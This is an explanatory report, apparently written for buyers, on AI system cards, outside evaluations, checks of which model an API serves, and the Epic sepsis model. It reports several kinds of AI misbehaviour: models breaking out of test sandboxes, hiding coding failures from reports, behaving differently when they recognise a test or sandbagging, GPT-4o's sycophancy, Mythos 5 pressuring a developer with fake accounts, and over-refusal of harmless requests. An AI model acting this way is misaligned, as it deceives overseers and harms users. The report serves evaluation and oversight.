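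The security argument for secrecy is narrower. A list of the websites a developer crawls could help someone plant misleading text for the next model to learn, and a full description of its safety filters could help an attacker get around them. These risks are good reasons to withhold some details, but they do not justify leaving out which languages the developer tested or how often the model was wrong.

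Orr doubts that longer lists would achieve much on their own, because they show what a developer included but not why. Developers build datasets through many improvised decisions and later present the process as orderly in their documentation. This criticism matters most to people who want to contest those decisions. A hospital may just need to know, for example, whether the training data contained patient records or the questions in the vendor's accuracy test.

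A large buyer can ask for such details under a confidentiality agreement, as it already does for SOC 2 reports, which would address most of the concern about competitors. A developer worried about copyright may still refuse, because a court can order a company to hand over confidential documents.

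## System cards from Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence of safety

The software company in the hospital example rents its model and has probably never seen the training data. But it can pass on the developer's system card, which contains much more about the model's behaviour than most model cards, including some results that embarrass the developer.

Two system cards are current in December 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and the two again share one model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both companies compare their models with thresholds they wrote themselves. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability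 to speed up AI research. Anthropic judged that its model posed a low risk of behaving unsafely in high-stakes situations.

### Six results and their conditions

The table lists a capability result, a misuse result and a result on unintended behaviour for each release. Help Net Security reported the Anthropic figures. The OpenAI results come from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the card at length.

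| Result | Who ran the test | Version and safeguards | Size of the test | What the company concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of known software flaws | Anthropic | Mythos, with looser safeguards than Fable | 1,829 flaws | Its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering |
| Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Fable, safeguards on | Early testing in three Anthropic products | The safeguards are as robust as before |
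| Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | Anthropic | Mythos, in a deliberately weakened sandbox | More than 1,800 scenarios | Risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour is low |
| Astra scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on professional tasks | OpenAI | Astra at "xhigh" effort, Fable at maximum | 122 tasks for Astra, 113 for Fable | Better work at about 5% of the cost |
| Astra and Sol resisted some attacks less well | OpenAI | Before OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse | No rate in the summary | The adjustment was needed |
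| Astra and Sol more often left known obstacles out of their reports | OpenAI | Compared with GPT-6 Astra | No rate in the summary | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests |

The first test used flaws that had already been published, which makes the results easy to mark, but the model may have read about some of the flaws during training. The score also leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal to a security team that has to check every report. For comparison, another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, found 81.3% of the flaws with its safeguards disabled.

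The fall in blocked requests helps customers whose harmless requests Fable used to refuse. It is weak evidence about misuse, because blocks fall both when the safeguards make fewer mistakes and when they miss more harmful requests. To tell these apart, someone has to send requests known to be harmful and count how many get through. A buyer concerned about misuse should look for that test in the card and ignore the 55% figure.

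Anthropic placed the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and set tasks that it could mostly solve only by breaking out, so a well-behaved model had to fail most of them. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in roughly 56 of 1,800 scenarios, or about 3.1%. The rate was 39% for Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Chance could move the Mythos 5.2 result by about 0.8 percentage points either way, so its difference from Opus 5.5 is not meaningful. The drop from Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be due to chance.

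OpenAI's lead on professional tasks comes from Agents' Last Exam, a test of assignments with several steps that gives partial credit. The leaderboard dropped nine of Fable's tasks because an older model had stepped in to answer, as happens when Fable's safeguards block a request. This is fair if the aim is to compare models, but someone who pays for Fable gets the older model's answer in those cases. If Fable averaged 60 points on its 113 tasks and scored nothing on the other nine, its average over all 122 would be

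60 × 113 / 122 ≈ 55.6

The choice of which tasks to count could therefore matter nearly as much as the reported gap between the two companies' models.

A favourable result from attack testing can become outdated within three months. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, drawn both from real use and from people trying to provoke failures. Eleven weeks later, the company disclosed that the 6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to ignore its rules. OpenAI changed what the models refuse, and thezvi considers the problem partly fixed. A buyer would want the attack success rates before and after that change, and confirmation that the later rate was measured on the version on sale.

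One section of OpenAI's card is called "Blocker Deception". According to a headline in The New Stack, the company's tests found Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, points out that the headline leaves out what Astra was compared with. The starting rate also matters, because a rise from 30% to 60% would make most engineers stop trusting the model's account of its own work, but a rise from 1% to 2% would not.

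### What the results support

A result in a system card supports a claim about one version of a model, in one configuration, on a particular set of tasks. Such results are useful because few buyers could build 1,800 sandbox scenarios themselves, and running the same test on five models is a decent guide to which of them behaves worst.

The test conditions in a system card need careful reading, and developers themselves sometimes report them incorrectly. Two days after publishing its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had named Mythos instead of Fable. It also corrected the effort setting reported for Fable's best score on one benchmark from maximum to high. In September, OpenAI amended its GPT-6 Astra card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model. The distinction matters because a model may do well on tests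 that resemble its training without behaving as well elsewhere.

Unfavourable results are the most believable, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness. A buyer can take the reported failures nearly at face value and plan for them. For example, a firm that uses Astra to write software should run the tests itself before accepting the model's output as finished.

A card also sets out the company's reasoning, which gives outsiders something to dispute. Anthropic had teams of experts use Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific projects to judge whether it had crossed the company's next threshold for biological risk. In passages of the card that thezvi quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, while their estimate for the reports produced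 with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic decided the model had not crossed the threshold. thezvi agreed, but objected that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed the decision.

The objection seems right. A threshold is much more useful as evidence when the company commits to a number before it runs the test. Without that number, readers learn what Anthropic's experts thought after seeing the results. Their judgment may be sound, but nobody can check it the way they could check a pass mark.

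### From the developer's model to the buyer's product

None of the six results was measured on the hospital's chatbot. The software company wrote the chatbot's instructions, connected it to an appointment system and chose an effort setting, probably a cheaper one than those used for the headline scores. The chatbot's users are patients, some of them frightened or writing in a second language, and few resemble professional model testers.

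Unlike the model in the sandbox test, the hospital's chatbot has no puzzle to solve by breaking out of its environment. The nearest equivalent might be a patient who wants an earlier appointment when the normal booking tool returns an error. The 3.1% figure gives the hospital a reason to ask whether the chatbot would report the error or try another route and move someone else's booking, but it doesn't estimate how often this would happen. The real rate might be far lower, because most patients' requests don't give a model a reason to break rules, or higher if the software company gave the chatbot wide permissions and no clear instruction to stop.

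The failures reported in a system card are more likely than the good results to carry over to a product built on the model. If the model gives way to a certain kind of attack in the developer's tests, the product probably will too, unless the vendor has added a filter that stops the attack. A careless system prompt or a new tool may be enough to undo a good refusal rate, and the developer may also change the model after publishing the card. The hospital can therefore base its own tests on the card's list of failures, and it should ask the vendor for the finished chatbot's results on each failure that could hurt a patient.

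### What outsiders have measured

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, measures something close to the hospital's main worry, which is how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. Among the questions the model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

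The 59% is a share of the questions Astra failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest is wrong on about 18% of all questions. A model that answers only 30% correctly but guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest is wrong on about 8%, and declines to answer 62%. A researcher might prefer the first model, but the hospital might well prefer the second, because a patient told to phone the front desk is safer than one given invented instructions about fasting. The test also mostly measures what a model has memorised, so a chatbot that looks up answers in the hospital's own documents could do better or worse than either figure suggests.

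The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median of about 15 hours and $168 per run, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute tested Astra without the public version's guardrails. It added in its own account, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

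Twelve successes out of twelve are convincing evidence that the model can do this, despite those conditions. They do not show how the public version of Astra would respond to a criminal asking for help, because that depends on the safeguards the institute had switched off. The result matters to the hospital mainly for its own defences, since attackers may gain access to something comparable. The institute also said the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating, so an outsider has backed the company's reasoning.

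Outside testers sometimes disagree with the company or with one another. On biology, thezvi reads OpenAI's own tests as showing little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while the firm Sequitur Research found large improvements and another tester, SecureBio, found gains in some areas and losses in others. On cybersecurity, the firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. This is broadly consistent with the Zero Energy results, because GPT-6 Astra also broke into the network in every run it finished, though more slowly and at higher cost.

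### When a model treats the situation as a test

A test is useful because people expect the model to behave the same way afterwards. That expectation weakens if the model can tell tests from real work, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They look for it in what the model writes and, with tools for reading its internal activity, in signals that don't appear in its writing.

OpenAI reported more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released the same month, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

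Anthropic also published figures on evaluation awareness. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that an investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed transcripts from automated behaviour audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more was supposed to mean that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema argues that the wording leaves it unclear how common awareness was, and that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

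The second complaint is the more important one. Awareness does no harm to a test if the model behaves the same either way. If it doesn't, the measured failure rate is a mixture:

measured rate = (share of tests the model recognises × failure rate when it does) + (share it does not recognise × failure rate when it does not)

A model might misbehave in 10% of situations it treats as real and 1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 43% of tests, the measured rate is about 6%. If it recognises 96% of them, the measured rate is about 1.4%. A developer comparing the two figures would see an apparent improvement, even though the model's behaviour in real use had not changed.

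*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some early evidence of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told about a test. The experiment gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a behaviour benchmark. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rates for Fable 5.1 were nearly the same, at 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, so the exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight. But they suggest that Fable 5.2 is more sensitive than its predecessor to being told about a test.

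Test awareness could explain some or all of the fall in sandbox escapes, from 21% for Mythos 5.1 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. If the newer model recognised 43% of the tests and behaved perfectly in those, and the older model had ignored its suspicions, awareness would only bring the rate down to about 12%. Better training would have to explain the rest. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that considers this possibility may not act on it, but if the 96% figure applied to the sandbox test, awareness could account for the whole improvement. Nobody seems to have published the figure for that test, so how much of the improvement is due to awareness remains unclear.

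The institute and Anthropic have had a similar disagreement over an earlier model. During one of the institute's evaluations, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in the test. Newer models behaved better, but the two disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of the test.

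Awareness of being tested can also distort capability results. thezvi suspects that Astra recognised some of its biology tests and underperformed on them, which researchers call sandbagging. He infers this from scores that look low for such a strong model and from possible signs of sandbagging in some outside testers' work. Sandbagging is only one possible explanation, but the possibility makes a low score on a dangerous skill less reassuring than it was when models couldn't tell they were being tested.

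Records of real use therefore become more valuable to the hospital relative to staged tests. The vendor could share a sample of real conversations, with patients' details removed, and let the hospital's staff count the mistakes.

### Late and missing cards, and California's law

Developers have sometimes published a card late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and dated its model card 20 August.

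The GPT-4.1 case is the most awkward for buyers. OpenAI at first offered the model only through its API, to companies that build products such as hospital chatbots. Its argument that the model did not need a system card because it was not at the frontier had some merit, since a model no more capable than an existing one adds little to the risk of catastrophe. But a buyer may need to know a model's refusal rates or known weaknesses even if it is not at the frontier.

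California has since made part of this practice law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. By the time they release a new or substantially modified covered model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, gives the results and states how far outside evaluators took part. All covered developers must state the model's intended uses, its supported languages and any general restrictions on its use.

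A six-week gap like Grok 4's would therefore probably break the law today if the model were above the computing threshold. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

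The law helps a buyer less than its title suggests. It defines catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not require an accuracy figure, an error rate for medical questions or a test of how the model treats distressed users. A developer could comply fully and tell the hospital nothing about any of these. The threshold also counts computing operations rather than ability, so a strong model trained cheaply can fall outside the law altogether. (The European Union has separate documentation duties.)

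### Outside assessors with inside access

Most outside testers see a model for a short time, through an interface the developer provides. Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access much like that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI also notes there that Apollo had already contributed alignment tests to the September system card for GPT-6 Astra.

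| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Can the company remove material? | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information |
| Control over publication | No veto over METR's reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

Inside access is probably the best available response to evaluation awareness. Someone who can read transcripts of a model doing a company's everyday work depends less on staged tests and can check whether the published results are a fair selection. Anthropic says it already relies partly on reviews of internal transcripts and on monitoring during training, but until now readers have had to trust its account of what these showed.

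When a company redacts a report, the detail is lost for good, though readers can ask what kind of detail it was. Delaying publication can make the whole report out of date. Anthropic published cards for versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos between June and November, so a report held back for three months could easily describe a model that customers had stopped using. The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's authority, because examiners have legal powers and METR is there by agreement. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

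In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for models that greatly accelerate AI research. In November, shortly before the card came out, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to three. thezvi argues that this estimate left Anthropic no grounds for confidence in its conclusion. METR's figure concerned a newer internal model, so the two statements do not flatly contradict each other, but he notes that the models are reasonably close in ability.

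## Whether the documented model is the one the buyer is served

A fully accurate system card can still describe a different model from the one the hospital's patients use. The software company's code sends a model's name to the developer's computers and gets text back, but the text doesn't show which weights, instructions or filters produced it. In several incidents since 2025, people used a different model from the one a test or announcement had described.

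### An update under an unchanged name

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the following year, all under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update of 25 April 2025, which the company had tested before release, made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

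| Test | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | None tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it was slightly off |

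OpenAI released the update because the measurements were good and the experts had only an impression that something was wrong. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial and the training probably shared a bias.

OpenAI expected its ChatGPT update to be subtle and did not announce it. Late on 27 April, it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. Because the update went to ChatGPT, a company that used a fixed version through the API may never have received it.

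### Worse answers without a new model

In August and September 2025, some of Anthropic's models gave worse answers, although the company had not replaced them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the company's servers and software.

From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Meanwhile, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. New code for choosing each token also exposed a compiler bug that could exclude the most probable token.

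Customers could all have read the same system card, but their exposure to the faults depended heavily on the host. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The other two faults affected neither platform.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. That may well be true, but customers whose answers got worse needed to know, whether the cause was a policy or an accident.

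### The version on the leaderboard

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025, it advertised the LMArena score of a different version from the one people could download. LMArena is a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The version tested there scored 1417, above GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

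In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked Maverick model was customised to suit human preferences. LMArena then added the released version, which came 32nd, according to a social media post cited in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Part of the ranked version's appeal was its presentation. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that it fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for features such as length and formatting.

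Meta replied that it had been experimenting. In its announcement, which Willison also quoted, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", so a careful reader could have suspected that the ranked model was not the released one. A buyer who missed those words and chose Maverick for its ranking got a model that LMArena had not yet ranked.

### The app and the API

A developer's own app and its API can also behave differently. In October 2026, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on voters' questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how and when to vote were wrong or out of date. Claude got about one in three of these wrong, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave Michigan voters registration deadlines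 later than the real ones.

Anthropic responded that the researchers had done part of the work through the API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said that in a separate internal study it had found Claude's API answers comparable to those on the web interface.

It isn't clear which safeguards Anthropic meant. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) lists a banner that sends people with voting questions to TurboVote, an outside service, and web searches for up-to-date information on results. A missing search could easily explain an outdated deadline, while a missing banner would deprive a voter of a better source without making Claude's own answer less accurate.

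A company that builds on the API has to supply the missing safeguards itself if Anthropic is right about the test. If the nonprofit is right, the safeguards on the web interface did little for accuracy, and the company needs something better.

### How the served model can change

Each request from the hospital's chatbot includes a model name. A dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to one release, whereas a general name such as gpt-5 can refer to whichever release the developer currently recommends. If the software company uses the general name, its product can switch to a new model without anyone at the company editing the code.

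The request may then pass through a reseller. Authorised hosts such as Amazon Bedrock publish their arrangements with developers, but some resellers are unofficial. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They examined three of these services in detail. Of 24 endpoints (addresses to which a program sends requests for a particular model), 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. One endpoint advertised as GPT-4o-mini answered more like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

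When Zhang and colleagues tried the identity test on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the claimed model and missed 5% of the substitutions. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the test at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions there was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. A buyer can therefore get much worse answers even from a service that passes the identity test.

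The host's software routes each request to a server and sometimes chooses between models. A host may send easy questions to a cheaper model, or use one when traffic is heavy. In one disclosed example of routing, Fable passes blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic misdirected some Sonnet 4 requests by accident at the same stage.

The host can also add instructions that the customer never sees. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran with an altered system prompt for users on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

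The buyer may be served a compressed copy of the documented model. Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers. A host can round these to 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values instead of 65,536 but cuts the memory needed to about a quarter and makes the model cheaper to run. Rounding matters most where two tokens were almost equally likely, since a small error can change which one is chosen. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that an outsider can sometimes detect this compression from the answers, depending on the model and the questions.

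A filter may block or replace the model's answer before the patient sees it, and a host can tighten or loosen the filter without releasing a new model.

### Testing which model an API serves

Outsiders can check an API by comparing its answers with answers from a copy they trust. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test. In a typical run, they sent 25 prompts and collected an average of ten answers to each from the host, and did the same with the trusted copy. They measured how well two answers to a prompt matched by counting the positions where both had the same character, then calculated

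distance = average match within the host's answers + average match within the trusted answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, and the distance is close to zero. A tester can estimate how large a distance chance could produce by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the distance each time.

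Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. They found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Only two of the nine hosts disclosed any technique that could alter the answers. But a difference doesn't prove cheating or lower quality. On a coding task, the measured distance between an endpoint's answers and those of the published weights explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap.

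The newest tests are cheaper. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that asks a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so 50 answers to each of five such questions make a usable fingerprint. For the four models studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. It works on closed models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol because the trusted answers used for comparison can come from the developer's own API.

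The fingerprint test's main weakness is that a model can fail it when only its instructions or settings have changed. When Miao and colleagues made such changes, several models failed often, and GPT-6 Sol failed every time after the larger ones, such as a new persona. The hospital's chatbot has its own system prompt, so it would probably fail even if it ran the model in the contract. *AgentProv* (2026) describes the same problem with tests that rely on text, and instead compares which tools models choose to call. The software company is better placed to run a fingerprint test because it can send requests to its host without the chatbot's instructions.

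A dishonest host could also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this by scoring how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Honest hosts use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for that shift before counting the answers that are still surprising. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution rate at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials, but in one trial it never did. It wrongly flagged honest hosts at most 6.9% of the time. The method requires the claimed model's weights, so a customer can't use it on Claude or GPT-6.

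None of these comparisons can show that a developer's own API serves the model described in its system card, because that API is usually the trusted reference. But a customer can compare the API's current answers with its past ones. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used these to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They estimated that checking one endpoint hourly would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities.

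Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. They search for prompts to which a model gives two different first tokens about equally often, because a tiny change in the weights can upset that balance. They found such prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tested. These methods are good at showing that something changed, but a harmless software update can also trigger them.

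### A buyer's repeat test

The hospital mainly needs to know whether the answers have become worse, and it can find out by asking the same questions again. Suppose its staff write 200 questions and agree on what counts as a correct answer. The chatbot passes 95% of them in January and 90% in June. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.026

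The fall of 5 percentage points is about 1.9 standard errors. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. With 500 questions per run, the same fall is about 3.0 standard errors, and chance would produce such a gap about 0.3% of the time.

If the hospital investigates only when the gap exceeds 2 standard errors, it would miss a real drop of this size more than half the time with 200 questions and about 15% of the time with 500.

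The hospital can get more out of 200 questions by using the same ones in both runs and counting the answers that changed. Suppose 12 questions went from pass to fail and 2 went from fail to pass. If the chatbot had not changed, moves in each direction would be equally likely, and the imbalance is

(12 − 2) / √(12 + 2) ≈ 2.7 standard errors

This is considerably stronger evidence than 1.9, although the overall fall is the same 10 passes. The marking also has to stay the same, because if a language model marks the answers, an update to that model could look like a decline in the chatbot.

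Even 500 questions won't reveal a rare fault. When 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, about four of the 500 would have been misrouted, and some of those answers may have been fine. The 16% peak lasted an hour, so a monthly test would almost certainly have missed it. Anthropic's faulty routing also tended to keep a conversation on the same wrong server, so the hospital should start a new conversation for each question. Otherwise the answers are not independent, and the calculation overstates the result's precision.

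The choice of questions matters as much as the number. OpenAI missed the flattery partly because none of its release tests checked for it. The hospital could include questions in which a patient insists on something false, such as being allowed to eat breakfast before an operation, and check whether the chatbot agrees.

### Pinned versions, change notices and retirement dates

Developers typically let customers pin a version, which means requesting one fixed release by name. Pinning would have protected a customer from an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025, if the developer kept the older version running. It gives much less protection against changes to the systems that run the model. Customers who requested Claude Sonnet 4 by name during the 2025 faults still got worse answers, because the faults were in the servers.

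Monitoring suggests that changes are fairly common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues counted 9 likely changes at the host Fireworks over a combined 4.1 years of monitoring, or about 2.2 per endpoint per year. At Chutes, another host, the rate was 0.8. Some of the changes detected may have been harmless changes to hardware or software.

A change notice is useful only if it covers the product the buyer uses and arrives in time. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised on its website to announce changes to the models in ChatGPT, even subtle ones, and to list their known limitations. It did not extend that promise to the API. A developer also can't give advance notice of a fault it hasn't found. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first of the 2025 faults began, Anthropic reported in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, that it had identified their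 causes.

A pinned version stops working on its retirement date. Knowing the date gives the customer time to prepare but doesn't guarantee that the replacement will behave the same way. If the hospital's repeat test takes three weeks to run and review, and the software company needs another month to fix any problems, 30 days' notice is too short.

The hospital also has no direct claim to any of these notices, because the developer's customer is the software company. The hospital's contract with that company would have to name the exact version and the host, and require notice before either changes. The notice requirement should also cover the system prompt, filters and search tools. An auditor may have tested whether the company approves changes to these, but approving a change doesn't oblige the company to tell the hospital. The company could also record the version and configuration behind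 each answer, so that staff who find a dangerous answer can work out which other patients may have received a similar one.

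## Vendor accuracy figures tested on a buyer's own data: the Epic sepsis model

Even when a vendor calculates an accuracy figure honestly, a hospital can get much worse results with its own patients. The best-documented case is Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The model is an older kind of AI than the chatbot. In 2021, Epic's software held the health records of more than half of US hospitals and health systems. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, so a few hours' warning would be valuable.

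The first version, released in 2018, uses facts from a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites in its documentation for customers.

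The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would get an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

### The Michigan test

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model using their own hospital's patients. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model's AUC was 0.63.

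The AUC of 0.63 describes how well the model ranks patients, not the share of its alerts that were right. A hospital also has to choose a threshold, the score at which staff get an alert. The researchers used a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the results at that threshold.

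| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with sepsis who triggered an alert | 33% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without sepsis who did not trigger one | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of patients with an alert who had sepsis | 12% |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it flagged 18% of all hospitalized patients. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case of sepsis.

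### Why most alerts were wrong

Because most patients don't have sepsis, even a specificity of 83% produces many false alerts. The table applies the Michigan sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals, one where 7% of patients have sepsis (close to Michigan's 6.6%) and one where 20% do.

| | 7% have sepsis | 20% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 200 |
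| Correct alerts (33% of them) | 23 | 66 |
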